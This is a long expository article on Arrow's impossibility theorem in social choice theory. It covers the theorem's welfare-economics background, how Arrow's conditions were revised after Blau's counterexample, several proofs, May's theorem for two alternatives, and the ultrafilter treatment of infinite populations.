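# Arrow's impossibility theorem: combining individual orderings into a social ordering

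## The problem of building a social ordering from individual orderings

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, a field between economics and philosophy that studies how groups can turn their members' preferences into collective decisions. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could combine everyone's rankings of some options into one consistent group ranking. In its now standard wording, the theorem is that with three or more options, no rule can do this for every possible combination of individual rankings while also meeting three requirements that look mild: the group prefers one option to another whenever every member does, its ranking of any two options depends only on how members rank those two, and no single member's preferences always determine the group's.

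### The majority cycle

Majority voting already runs into trouble with three voters. Suppose three people rank three options, from best to worst, like this:

- Person 1: A, B, C
- Person 2: B, C, A
- Person 3: C, A, B

The group votes on the options two at a time. Between A and B, persons 1 and 3 vote for A and person 2 votes for B, so A wins by two to one. Between B and C, persons 1 and 2 vote for B and person 3 votes for C, so B wins by two to one. Between A and C, persons 2 and 3 vote for C and person 1 votes for A, so C wins by two to one, even though A beats B and B beats C. Whichever option the group picks, two of its three members would have preferred the same other option.

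The Marquis de Condorcet published this "paradox of voting" in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). Each person in the example has a consistent ranking with a top choice, but the majority's preferences have no top choice.

A committee that votes on pairs in sequence will still reach a decision, but the order of the votes determines the outcome. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it is between A and C, C wins and then loses to B. The option left out of the first vote always wins. Arrow thought Congress had recently provided a pure example when it chose between no federal aid to education, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

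### Alternatives, orderings, profiles

Arrow wanted to know whether the problem was specific to majority voting or more general, so he needed a way to describe all possible rules at once. His notation is still standard.

An *alternative*, or social state, is one of the mutually exclusive options to be ranked. In an election, the alternatives are candidates. In welfare economics, which judges whether one policy or state of the economy is better for society than another, an alternative can be a complete description of society. Arrow's most precise version specifies how much of each commodity each person holds, how much each person works, where every productive resource goes, and how much there is of each collective activity, such as "the erection of statues to famous men". Lower-case letters x, y, z stand for alternatives.

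The basic relation is R, where x R y means that x is at least as good as y. Arrow asks two things of it:

- For all x and y, either x R y or y R x (or both). Any two alternatives are comparable.
- For all x, y and z, if x R y and y R z, then x R z. This is transitivity.

A relation with both properties is a *weak ordering*, "weak" because it allows ties. *Strict preference*, x P y, means that y R x is false. *Indifference*, x I y, means that x R y and y R x are both true. For example, someone who likes x best and finds y and z equally good has a weak ordering with x P y, x P z and y I z.

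R₁ is person 1's ordering, R₂ is person 2's, and R with no subscript is society's. A *profile* is a list of orderings ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩, one for each person. The three rankings in the voting example make up one profile. Three alternatives can be weakly ordered in 13 ways (six with no ties, six with one tied pair, and one in which everything ties), so three people can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles.

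A *social welfare function*, in Arrow's sense, is a rule that assigns a social ordering R to each profile in its domain. With three people and three alternatives, it can be written as a table of up to 2,197 rows, each pairing a profile with a social ordering. Two easy but unattractive ways to fill in the table are to copy person 1's ordering into every row and to write the same ordering in every row regardless of individual preferences. Arrow compared the second to the Platonic belief in a social good that exists independently of what individuals want. Pairwise majority voting is far more attractive, and it produces an ordering at many profiles. But at Condorcet's profile it gives A P B, B P C and C P A, which is not an ordering, so majority voting cannot fill the whole table.

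Arrow wanted a rule that covers every possible profile of individual orderings, even though a society has only one profile at a time. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, this was because people need the rule before they find out what everyone's preferences are. The more they know in advance, the fewer profiles the rule has to cover. He wanted the rule to give a social ordering for each profile, and not just a winner, because a community faces the same kind of choice repeatedly, sometimes with one of the options unavailable. With an ordering, it can choose the highest-ranked alternative that is still available.

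### Why economists wanted a social ordering

Earlier welfare economists ranked social states by the sum of everyone's satisfaction. By the 1930s, many economists no longer believed that anyone could calculate this sum. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the task to taking a temperature with many thermometers, each working on its own principle and none calibrated to the others. An economist could take a weighted average of the readings, but had no reason to prefer any set of weights, including equal ones.

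The Pareto criterion survived. Under this criterion, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Few people object to it, but it rarely settles a choice between policies, since most policies help some people and hurt others. Hicks defined an optimum as a position from which no such improvement is possible, and acknowledged that there would be indefinitely many optima, which differ in who gets the wealth. Arrow gave the example of an excise tax on a single commodity. Under the usual assumptions, abolishing the tax and suitably redistributing income can leave everyone better off. But many redistributions would do that, and society has to pick one before it can act. He also saw no reason for society to consider only changes that hurt nobody, unless the status quo has some special moral standing.

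The economist Nicholas Kaldor tried to draw further conclusions from individual orderings alone. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, the argument began with Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landlords and helped people who bought bread. Roy Harrod had argued that calling this a gain for the community required treating the people affected as equal in some sense, an assumption that Lionel Robbins thought economists had no justification for making. Kaldor replied in 1939 that economists did not need to compare persons if the gainers *could* compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Whether anyone should pay the compensation was a political question.

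Two years later Tibor Scitovsky found a flaw in the test, which the entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains. When a change increases the total of one good and reduces the total of another, the test can approve the change and then approve reversing it. In a small example, Adam values one loaf of bread as much as two bottles of wine, while Eve values one bottle as much as two loaves.

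| | Adam has | Eve has |
|---|---|---|
| State x | 2 loaves | 8 loaves, 4 bottles |
| State y | 4 loaves, 8 bottles | 2 bottles |
| State y, after Adam compensates Eve | 3 loaves | 1 loaf, 10 bottles |
| State x, after Eve compensates Adam | 10 loaves, 1 bottle | 3 bottles |

Going from x to y, Adam gains and Eve loses. But in y Adam could give Eve a loaf and all his wine, which would leave him with three loaves instead of the two he had in x, and her with the equivalent of 21 loaves instead of 16. So y passes the test against x. Going back to x, Eve gains and Adam loses. But in x Eve could give Adam all her bread and one bottle, which would leave her with three bottles instead of the two she had in y, and him with the equivalent of 21 bottles instead of 16. So x also passes the test against y. Neither x nor y allows a swap that Adam and Eve would both accept, so poor initial bargaining does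 not explain the result either.

Scitovsky's remedy was to call y better than x only if the move from x to y passes and the move back fails. That removes the contradiction, but in the example above it leaves x and y unranked, roughly as the Pareto criterion did. In 1950 Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter test, comparing everything that redistribution could achieve in one situation with everything it could achieve in the other, but it does not rank this pair either. Arrow saw the reversal as the same kind of failure as the voting paradox. Each arises only under some possible preferences, but he considered a method unsatisfactory unless those preferences could be ruled out in advance.

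### The Bergson–Samuelson function

Abram Bergson, who at the time published under the name Burk, introduced a "social welfare function" in *A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics* (Burk, 1938), and Samuelson developed it in his *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). The function assigns a number to every social state, and society should choose the feasible state with the highest number. Only the order of the numbers matters. Unlike the Pareto criterion, the function can rank two states even when moving from one to the other benefits some people and harms others, because it includes a judgment about how to trade off their interests.

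Bergson and Samuelson left open whose judgment the social welfare function should represent. Samuelson wrote that "any possible opinion is admissible", a remark that Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, quote in explaining why they consider the function useless for policy as it stood. The function respected the Pareto criterion, but its form was otherwise left open. An egalitarian and an admirer of aristocracy can each write one down, and if they live in the same country, the theory gives them no way to settle on one function.

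Arrow used Bergson's term "social welfare function" for something different, which has confused readers ever since. Bergson's function expresses an ethical view that somebody already holds, while Arrow's is a procedure for people who hold different views. Arrow described it as in effect a method for choosing which Bergson function to apply. He also argued that his theorem counted against Bergson's version, since that too has to yield a social ordering for each set of individual tastes. Samuelson never accepted this, and *The Death of Welfare Economics* (Igersheim, 2019) traces a controversy between him and Arrow that lasted more than fifty years.

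### Orderings only, and orderings of what

Arrow admitted only orderings as inputs, with no information about how strongly anyone prefers anything. In his 1951 book, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Suppose person 1 scores A at 2 and B at 1, while person 2 scores A at 0 and B at 3. B wins on total score, by 4 to 2. Now multiply person 1's scores by ten. They describe the same preferences in smaller units, but A now wins by 20 to 13. Unless something fixes how one person's units relate to another's, the total depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, however accurately each person's preferences are measured. Arrow thought that nothing did, so he saw no use in collecting the scores. He acknowledged how much his theorem depended on this, and offered a restatement that began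 by excluding interpersonal comparisons of utility.

Arrow also decided to let people rank social states by any standard they like. A believer in equality might rank them by how equal incomes are, and a member of Thorstein Veblen's leisure class by how his income compares with his neighbours'. Arrow distinguished a person's *tastes*, which rank states by that person's own consumption, from their *values*, which also include their views about fairness, status or the good of others. (He credited Milton Friedman with pressing the distinction on him.) Markets respond only to tastes. Arrow's individual orderings reflect values, whereas Bergson's function used each person's tastes.

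Arrow admitted that the line between tastes and values is blurry, since a person may enjoy a neighbour's well-kept lawn almost as much as their own. He counted all preferences, even those about matters that seem to be none of a person's business. He saw the appeal of excluding these, but argued that deciding which preferences to discount is itself a value judgment, and that a man's dislike of factory smoke on his land does not differ in form from his distaste for heathenism in Central Africa. Amartya Sen's liberal paradox of 1970 depends on preferences about other people's affairs.

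### How the theorem appeared

Arrow's theorem grew out of a question he heard at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, where he spent the summer of 1948. Researchers there were applying game theory to military conflict and treating whole countries as players with utility functions. During a coffee break, the philosopher Olaf Helmer asked how a country could have a utility function. According to the abstract of a talk by Igersheim, posted by the University of Lausanne, Arrow saw within a few days that the voting paradox would recur whatever rule he tried, and he wrote up the result in a RAND report dated 26 September 1948. He did not know Condorcet's work at the time. Shortly before, he had worked out a case in which majority voting does give an ordering, then found that Duncan Black had already published it.

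Arrow presented a version of the impossibility result at the Econometric Society's meeting in December 1948. He published an article on it in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1950 and the full treatment, also his doctoral dissertation, as the book *Social Choice and Individual Values* in 1951. He called the result a "possibility theorem" in both the article and the book.

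## Arrow's conditions and how their wording changed from 1950 to 1963

Arrow's 1950 article placed five conditions on a social welfare function. Textbooks today usually list a different set of five. Arrow revised the list for the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* in 1963, after Julian Blau showed that the original statement of the theorem was false.

### The conditions of 1950

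Arrow required the social ordering, like each person's, to compare every pair of alternatives (Axiom I) and to be transitive (Axiom II). He made this part of the definition of a social welfare function, so a rule that produces a cycle at any profile in its domain does not count as one. Arrow then stated five conditions, for two people to keep the proof short, though he noted that his results hold for any number:

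1. *Admissible domain.* The function gives a social ordering for every admissible profile.
2. *Positive association.* Suppose society prefers x to y. If x then rises, or at least does not fall, in each person's ordering, and nothing else in those orderings changes, society still prefers x to y.
3. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Take any set S of alternatives and any two profiles. If each person orders the members of S the same way in both profiles, society makes the same choice from S in both.
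4. *Non-imposition.* There is no pair of distinct alternatives x and y such that x R y at every profile.
5. *Non-dictatorship.* There is no person i such that, for all x and y, society prefers x to y whenever i does, whatever the other people's orderings.

The word "admissible" in Condition 1 means that the rule need not cover profiles that economists can rule out in advance. Arrow wanted the theorem to apply to an economy where people care only about their own consumption and always want more of each good. In his example, two people divide ten units of each of two goods. Person 1 gets either five units of the first good and one of the second, or four and two, or three and three, and person 2 gets the rest. Moving from one division to another always gives each person more of one good and less of the other, so either person could rank the three divisions in any order.

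Arrow wrote that Condition 2 is there because the subject is social welfare and not "illfare". The textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* describes a rule that would fail this condition. A society finds one member's opinions so strange that it prefers b to a whenever that member prefers a to b. Under this rule, an alternative can fall in the social ordering because that member has come to like it more.

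Condition 4 excludes rules that make some preferences taboo. If x R y at every profile, the community can never prefer y to x, even when every member does. One such pair violates the condition. Arrow admitted that this was stricter than necessary, since his argument needed only three alternatives with no choice among them fixed in advance. He thought that Conditions 2 and 4 together expressed "citizens' sovereignty", by analogy with the economists' idea of consumers' sovereignty.

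Arrow's theorem is that if people may rank at least three of the alternatives however they like, any social welfare function that meets Conditions 2 and 3 must be either imposed or dictatorial.

### Blau's counterexample

Arrow worked with exactly three alternatives. He argued that this lost nothing: if no acceptable rule can order three alternatives, then surely none can order more. Blau's article *The Existence of Social Welfare Functions* (1957) showed that this does not follow. Eichinger (2009), in *“A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare” (1950)*, sets out the counterexample. It has four alternatives, a, b, c and d, and at least three people, one of whom is called Glutton. The domain contains every profile that meets two restrictions:

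- Each person puts d either above all of a, b and c or below all of them.
- Glutton and the others always disagree about d. If Glutton puts it first, everyone else puts it last, and if Glutton puts it last, everyone else puts it first.

Every combination of individual orderings of a, b and c occurs somewhere in the domain. Blau calls such a set of three alternatives a *free triple*. The domain therefore includes three alternatives that everyone can order in any way, as Arrow's theorem required.

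Suppose society orders a, b and c as Glutton does, and puts d where the others put it. If Glutton has the ranking a, b, c, d and everyone else has d, c, b, a, the social ranking is d, a, b, c. The result is always an ordering, because it is Glutton's ordering of three alternatives with d added at one end. Society follows Glutton on any pair from a, b and c, and follows the others on any pair that includes d, so positive association and independence hold and nobody is a dictator. No pair has a fixed ranking, so the rule is not imposed either. The theorem as Arrow had worded it was therefore false.

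Arrow's argument proves that somebody dictates over the free triple, and in the example Glutton does. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, call such a person a dictator on a subset. But Condition 5 excludes only a person who dictates over *all* the alternatives. A rule for four alternatives can therefore satisfy Condition 5 and still be a dictatorship when restricted to three of them.

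Blau repaired the theorem by requiring the rule to accept every logically possible profile. In *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, Murakami (1961) accepted the criticism but objected that the repaired theorem rested on far stronger assumptions and seemed to lose much of its practical significance. He argued that the essence of Arrow's reasoning still held.

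Both of Murakami's points have merit. A rule that lets Glutton settle three of the four alternatives for everybody is not the kind of rule Arrow was hoping to find. The economy of selfish consumers that Arrow wanted to cover does not meet the stronger requirement, since nobody in it ever prefers to have less of everything. Such economies need their own theorems. Le Breton and Weymark survey these and report that some version of the impossibility typically holds for social welfare functions. They describe the original mistake as minor.

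### The form now standard

Arrow gave a corrected version in the 1963 edition, and the conditions now have the following standard form, where X is the set of alternatives and R is the social preference that the rule assigns to a profile.

- *Unrestricted Domain.* The rule accepts every list ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ of weak orderings of X.
- *Social Ordering.* At every profile in the domain, R is a weak ordering of X.
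- *Weak Pareto.* At every profile in the domain, and for all x and y, if x Pᵢ y for every person i, then x P y.
- *Independence.* For all x and y, and any two profiles in the domain, if each person ranks x and y the same way in both profiles, then society ranks x and y the same way in both.
- *Non-Dictatorship.* There is no person d such that, at every profile in the domain and for all x and y, x P_d y implies x P y.

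**Arrow's theorem.** For a finite number of people and at least three alternatives, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

| | 1950 | Standard form |
|---|---|---|
| Which profiles the rule covers | Condition 1: every admissible profile, with at least three alternatives that people may order freely | Unrestricted Domain: every logically possible profile |
| What the rule produces | Axioms I and II, as part of the definition of a social welfare function | Social Ordering, as a separate condition |
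| How society responds to its members | Condition 2 (positive association) and Condition 4 (non-imposition) | Weak Pareto |
| Which preferences count | Condition 3, for choices from any set S | Independence, for pairs |
| Whether one person always prevails | Condition 5 | Non-Dictatorship, unchanged |

Some authors still treat Social Ordering as part of the definition, so they count only four conditions. Making it a separate condition lets us ask what happens without it.

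The change to Weak Pareto made the theorem stronger. On an unrestricted domain, independence, positive association and non-imposition together imply Weak Pareto, so any rule that met the old conditions also meets the new ones. The reverse is not true. Suppose three people who are never indifferent choose between two alternatives, and the one with fewer supporters wins unless everybody agrees. This rule satisfies Weak Pareto but violates positive association, because an alternative with one supporter wins and then loses when it gains a second. Arrow's 1963 theorem does not need to assume positive association. Le Breton and Weymark note that Blau's corrected version still had a redundant axiom.

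Stating Independence for pairs is simpler and, as long as there is a social ordering, equivalent to Condition 3. Condition 3 implies the pairwise version because a pair is one possible choice of S. The converse holds because society's rankings of all the pairs determine the whole social ordering, and therefore what society would choose from any larger set.

Unrestricted Domain concerns the variety of preferences over a fixed set of alternatives, so a rule for just two alternatives can satisfy it. The condition is stronger than the theorem needs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some versions replace it with weaker ones. One of these, the free triple property, requires *every* set of three alternatives to be a free triple. Blau's domain lacks this property because nobody in it ever ranks d between a and b. The theorem also holds if nobody is ever indifferent between two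 alternatives, which reduces the number of profiles for three people and three alternatives from 2,197 to 216.

### Why the theorem needs all five conditions

For each condition there is a rule that fails it and satisfies the other four. Assume at least three people and three alternatives.

Without Unrestricted Domain, pairwise majority voting satisfies Arrow's other conditions for an odd number of people with single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when the alternatives lie along a line, such as a left-right spectrum, and each person has a favourite and likes alternatives less the further they are from it in either direction.

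If the domain is unrestricted, pairwise majority voting fails only Social Ordering, because it produces a cycle at Condorcet's profile. It follows unanimous preferences, ranks x and y using only people's preferences between x and y, and doesn't let any single person always get their way.

A fixed ranking violates only Weak Pareto. Suppose society ranks x above y and y above z at every profile. This ranking is always an ordering, and no individual dictates it. It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives because it does not depend on individual preferences at all. But society prefers x to z even when everyone prefers z to x.

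The *Borda count*, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, fails only Independence. It gives each alternative points for its place in each person's ranking and orders the alternatives by their totals. (Tied alternatives share the points for the places they occupy.) The totals always form an ordering, and if everyone prefers x to y, then x collects more points than y from every person. An example adapted from Arrow shows how Independence fails. Three people rank four candidates, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the four places:

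| | Persons 1 and 2 | Person 3 | Points for x | Points for z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | x, y, z, w | z, w, x, y | 10 | 8 |
| Second profile | x, z, w, y | z, w, x, y | 10 | 10 |

Between the two profiles, persons 1 and 2 move y to the bottom of their rankings. No one's ranking of x against z changes, but the social ordering goes from ranking x above z to ranking them as equal.

Finally, a rule that copies person 1's ordering at every profile fails only Non-Dictatorship. The social ranking is an ordering because it is person 1's ordering. If everyone prefers x to y, so does person 1, and therefore so does society. Society's ranking of x and y depends only on how person 1 ranks them.

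### Two alternatives and May's theorem

With only two alternatives, majority voting satisfies all five conditions. A cycle needs at least three alternatives, so Social Ordering requires only that the rule always rank one above the other or declare a tie. Independence has no effect because there is no third alternative for anyone to rank.

In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for two alternatives A and B, majority voting is the only rule that always gives a result (A, B or a tie) and satisfies three further conditions.

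- *Anonymity.* If people exchange preferences with one another, the result stays the same.
- *Neutrality.* If everyone swaps A and B in their preferences, the result swaps too.
- *Positive responsiveness.* If the result is a tie or a win for A, and one person's preference then shifts towards A, the result is a win for A.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that the result depends only on how many people prefer A, how many prefer B, and how many are indifferent. Suppose equally many prefer A and B. If everyone swaps the two in their ordering, these numbers stay the same, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to swap too, so it must be a tie. Now suppose that people who were indifferent come to prefer A, one at a time. By positive responsiveness, A wins as soon as the first of them does so, and keeps winning as others follow. The same argument works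 for B, so whichever alternative has more supporters wins.

May's conditions are stronger than Arrow's. Anonymity gives everyone equal influence, while Non-Dictatorship allows some people's votes to count for more than others'. Positive association only prevents added support for an alternative from hurting it, but positive responsiveness requires a single change of mind to break a tie.

With three or more alternatives, if May's conditions are applied to each pair separately, using only people's preferences over that pair, the only rule that satisfies them is pairwise majority voting, which can produce cycles instead of an ordering. Arrow's theorem assumes neither anonymity (equal treatment of voters) nor neutrality (equal treatment of alternatives), so giving up either one still leaves no rule that always produces a social ordering and satisfies Arrow's other conditions.

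### What an Arrovian dictator is

Non-Dictatorship has attracted the least discussion of the five conditions, but Arrow's definition of a dictator differs from the ordinary meaning in several ways.

Arrow's definition of a dictator covers only strict preferences. When a dictator is indifferent between x and y, society need not be. Its ranking can depend on other people's preferences or on facts unrelated to preferences, such as whether x respects people's rights better than y. For example, person 1 is a dictator under a rule that follows person 1's strict preferences and uses person 2's preferences to break person 1's ties.

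A dictator also has to be the same person at every profile, so a rule isn't dictatorial just because at each profile someone agrees with society about everything. The economist Aanund Hylland made a related point against writers who imposed Non-Dictatorship while considering only one profile. In that setting, a "dictator" is merely someone whose preferences match the social ones, and a democratic vote may happen to leave one person on the winning side of every issue.

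Arrow's definition of a dictator does not mention power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Zelig, a conformist who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever is nearest. He sits on a committee of three that decides by pairwise majority. His ordering is identical to that of the member sitting closest to him in every profile that can arise. Whenever Zelig strictly prefers x to y, at least two of the three members do, so x wins. This makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition, although he only follows others and the committee's voting is entirely democratic.

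Zelig can be a dictator only because the domain is restricted. Under Unrestricted Domain, in some profiles he prefers x to y while both of his colleagues prefer y to x, and the majority defeats him. A dictator on an unrestricted domain prevails even when everyone else disagrees, which is much closer to what the word normally means. Eichinger still doubts that the definition fully captures dictatorship, because it describes the outcomes of decisions, while dictatorship is a way of making them.

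Non-Dictatorship can also be too lenient, because on a restricted domain like the one in Blau's example, a rule can satisfy it and still leave most decisions to one person. Blau's Glutton is not a dictator, even though he alone determines how society ranks a, b and c.

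## How the theorem is proved

Arrow's 1950 proof covers only two people and three alternatives, and it takes up little more than a page. Today's textbook proofs cover any finite number of people and start from Weak Pareto. Like Arrow's, they show that if one person's preference prevails once against opposition, transitivity and independence imply that this person's preference also prevails on every other pair of alternatives.

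### Two people and three alternatives

Arrow assumed that some rule for two people, 1 and 2, meets all of his 1950 conditions. He drew three consequences from this assumption and then found a profile at which they contradict each other.

Consequence 1 is that if both people prefer x to y, society does too. By non-imposition, society prefers x to y at some profile. If x moves to the top of both people's orderings at that profile and nothing else changes, society still prefers x to y by positive association, and now both people do as well. By independence, the social ranking of x and y depends only on how the two people rank x and y, so society prefers x to y at every profile where both people do.

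Two terms from later proofs make Consequence 2 easier to state. A group is *decisive* for x over y if society prefers x to y whenever everyone in the group does, whatever the others prefer. It is *semi-decisive* for x over y if society prefers x to y whenever everyone in the group does and everyone else prefers y to x. Consequence 2 is that if person 1 alone is semi-decisive for x over y, then person 1 is decisive for x over y. To prove it, take any profile at which person 1 prefers x to y. Move x to the bottom of person 2's ordering, so that person 2 prefers y to x. Society now prefers x to y, because person 1 is semi-decisive. Then move x back up to its original place in person 2's ordering. By positive association, society still prefers x to y.

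Consequence 3 is that when the two people have opposite strict preferences between two alternatives, society is indifferent. Suppose this is false, and that at some profile person 1 prefers x to y, person 2 prefers y to x, and society prefers x to y. By independence, society does the same at every profile where the two people disagree about x and y in this way, so person 1 is semi-decisive for x over y. Five more profiles spread this victory to the other pairs:

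| Person 1 | Person 2 | Both agree, so | Person 1 already wins | Transitivity gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | y, z, x | y P z | x P y | x P z |
| y, x, z | z, y, x | y P x | x P z | y P z |
| y, z, x | z, x, y | z P x | y P z | y P x |
| z, y, x | x, z, y | z P y | y P x | z P x |
| z, x, y | x, y, z | x P y | z P x | z P y |

In the first row, both people prefer y to z, so society does too, by Consequence 1. Society also prefers x to y, because person 1 is semi-decisive for that pair, so by transitivity it prefers x to z. Person 2 prefers z to x, so by independence person 1 is also semi-decisive for x over z. The next result, in the second row, follows from this one.

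By the last row, person 1 is semi-decisive for all six ordered pairs. Consequence 2 then makes person 1 decisive for all six, and therefore a dictator, which violates Arrow's fifth condition. If society had sided with person 2 at the start, the same argument would have made person 2 a dictator. So society can't side with either of them and must be indifferent.

Now suppose person 1 has the ordering x, y, z and person 2 has z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so x P y. They disagree about y and z, so y I z, because a rule that followed one person's preference in a disagreement would make that person a dictator. By transitivity, x P z. But they also disagree about x and z, so x I z. x P z and x I z cannot both be true, so no rule for two people meets all the conditions.

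### Any finite number of people

The general proof first shows that a group that is semi-decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. It then shows that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group.

Suppose a group G is semi-decisive for x over y, and let z be any third alternative. By Unrestricted Domain, the rule accepts profiles of this kind:

- Members of G: x, y, z
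- Everyone else: y above both x and z, with x and z in any order

Society prefers x to y because G is semi-decisive. It prefers y to z by Weak Pareto, since everyone does. It therefore prefers x to z by Social Ordering. Independence implies that this result can depend only on how people rank x and z. All members of G prefer x to z, and the others may rank the two in any way. So G is decisive for x over z, not just semi-decisive. The proof does not need Consequence 2 or positive association, because it leaves open how the others rank x and z.

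We can use a similar profile to replace the upper alternative instead of the lower one. Members of G rank z first, x second and y third, and everyone else ranks both z and y above x, in either order. Everyone prefers z to x, and G secures x over y, so society prefers z to y. G is therefore decisive for z over y.

Replacing one alternative at a time extends G's power from one pair to any other. Reversing a pair requires a third alternative, z: power over the ranking of x over y extends to x over z, then to y over z, then to y over x. With only two alternatives there is no z, so the argument cannot start.

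For the second stage, note that the whole population is decisive, by Weak Pareto. Take any decisive group with at least two members and divide it into two smaller groups, G₁ and G₂. Unrestricted Domain allows this profile:

- Members of G₁: x, y, z
- Members of G₂: y, z, x
- Everyone else, if there is anyone: z, x, y

All members of G₁ and G₂ prefer y to z, and the two groups together are decisive, so society prefers y to z. By Social Ordering, society either prefers x to z or ranks z at least as high as x.

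If society prefers x to z, only members of G₁ share that preference and everybody else has the opposite one, so by Independence G₁ is semi-decisive for x over z. If society instead ranks z at least as high as x, it must prefer y to x, because it prefers y to z. Only members of G₂ prefer y to x, so G₂ is semi-decisive for y over x. In both cases, one of the two smaller groups is semi-decisive for some pair, and by the first stage it is decisive for every pair.

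We then divide that group in the same way, and repeat. Since the population is finite, the process ends with a single person who is decisive for every pair. That person is a dictator, which contradicts Non-Dictatorship.

Majority voting among three people avoids this, but only by producing a cycle. Any two people are decisive, so let G₁ be person 1 and G₂ be person 2. The profile above is then Condorcet's. The majority prefers y to z, as the proof requires. To avoid siding with person 1 alone, the rule must rank z above x, and to avoid siding with person 2 alone, it must rank x above y. It does both, so it ranks y above z, z above x, and x above y, which is a cycle.

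The second stage requires more of Social Ordering than the first does, because it infers y P x from y P z and z R x even when society is indifferent between z and x. If only strict preferences have to be transitive, this inference fails, and the process can stop at an oligarchy, a decisive group whose members each have a veto.

### Pivotal voters

Other proofs of the theorem don't use decisive groups. Salvador Barberà introduced one in 1980. He looked for a *pivotal* voter, someone who can change the social ranking of two alternatives by changing their own, and showed that such a voter must be a dictator. Geanakoplos (2005) simplified this in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* by looking for a voter who can move an alternative from the bottom of the social ordering to the top.

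His simplest proof begins with a lemma: if every person ranks an alternative b either first or last, with no ties, then society also ranks b first or last, even if half the people put it first and half put it last. Suppose society does not. Then there are two other alternatives, a and c, such that a R b and b R c. Now move c above a in everyone's ordering. Since b is at one end of each ordering, this can be done without changing how anyone ranks b against a or c. By Independence, a R b and b R c still hold, so a R c by transitivity. But everyone now prefers c to a, so Weak Pareto requires c P a, a contradiction.

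The next step starts with a profile at which everyone puts b last. By Weak Pareto, society puts it last too. People then move b to the top of their orderings one at a time. Once everyone has done so, b is at the top of the social ordering, so some person's move must take it off the bottom. This person is called n*. By the lemma, b can't land between the bottom and the top, so n*'s move takes it straight to the top.

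To see that n* dictates the ranking of any other two alternatives, a and c, consider a profile with three kinds of voters:

- People who moved before n*: b first
- n*: a above b, and b above c
- People who had not yet moved: b last

Everyone except n* can rank a and c however they like. Everyone ranks a against b as they did just before n* moved, when b was at the bottom of the social ordering, so society prefers a to b. Everyone ranks b against c as they did just after n* moved, when b was at the top, so society prefers b to c. Therefore society prefers a to c, as n* does.

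The remaining pairs are those that include b, such as a and b. Repeating the argument with c in the role of b shows that someone dictates the ranking of a and b. But n* changed society's ranking of a and b by moving b, which would be impossible if someone else dictated it, so that person is n*.

Pairwise majority voting with three people again shows where a non-dictatorial rule fails. The second person to move b is n*. If persons 1 and 3 both prefer c to a, the profile in the list above becomes b, c, a for person 1; a, b, c for person 2; and c, a, b for person 3. This is Condorcet's profile under different names. The majority prefers a to b and b to c, as the proof requires, but it also prefers c to a, so its preferences form a cycle instead of an ordering.

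### Infinite populations and invisible dictators

The division of decisive groups reaches a single person only because the population is finite. In 1970 Peter Fishburn proved that with infinitely many people, some rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, Non-Dictatorship included. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann explained why in 1972, by describing the whole family of decisive groups. If a rule satisfies Arrow's other conditions, its decisive groups have the following properties:

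- The whole population is decisive, and no empty group is.
- Any group that contains a decisive group is decisive.
- If two groups are decisive, the people who belong to both also form a decisive group.
- If the population is divided into two groups, exactly one of them is decisive.

When the whole population is split into two groups, the second stage of the general proof shows that at least one of them is decisive. *Arrow's Theorem by Arrow Theory* (2014) points out that they cannot both be decisive, because one group could prefer x to y while the other preferred y to x, and society would then have to rank each option above the other.

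The third property follows from one more profile. Suppose people in both decisive groups rank x, y, z, people only in the first rank z, x, y, people only in the second rank y, z, x, and everyone else ranks z, y, x. The first group makes society prefer x to y and the second makes it prefer y to z, so society prefers x to z. Only the people in both groups prefer x to z, so they are semi-decisive for that pair and therefore decisive for all pairs.

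Mathematicians call a family of groups with these four properties an *ultrafilter*. The simplest kind, a *principal* ultrafilter, consists of every group that includes one particular person, and that person is the dictator. Every ultrafilter on a finite population is principal, so Arrow's theorem follows, as *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) explains. *Applications of Ultrafilters in Ergodic Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory* (2013) proves the ultrafilter result for populations of any size, then treats Arrow's theorem as the finite case.

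The construction also works in reverse, turning any ultrafilter into a rule for social preference. Society prefers x to y exactly when the people who prefer x to y form a group in the ultrafilter. If society prefers x to y and y to z, then the people who hold both preferences also form a group in the ultrafilter. They all prefer x to z, so society does too. Each person prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent between them, and exactly one of these three groups belongs to the ultrafilter, so society always prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent.

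Infinite populations also have ultrafilters that are not principal. In a population numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, no finite group is decisive under a non-principal ultrafilter. If a million people prefer y to x and everyone else prefers x to y, society prefers x to y. But when the odd-numbered people disagree with the even-numbered ones, the same side wins on every pair of alternatives. If that side is divided in two, one half always wins against everybody else. The division can be repeated forever without reaching an individual.

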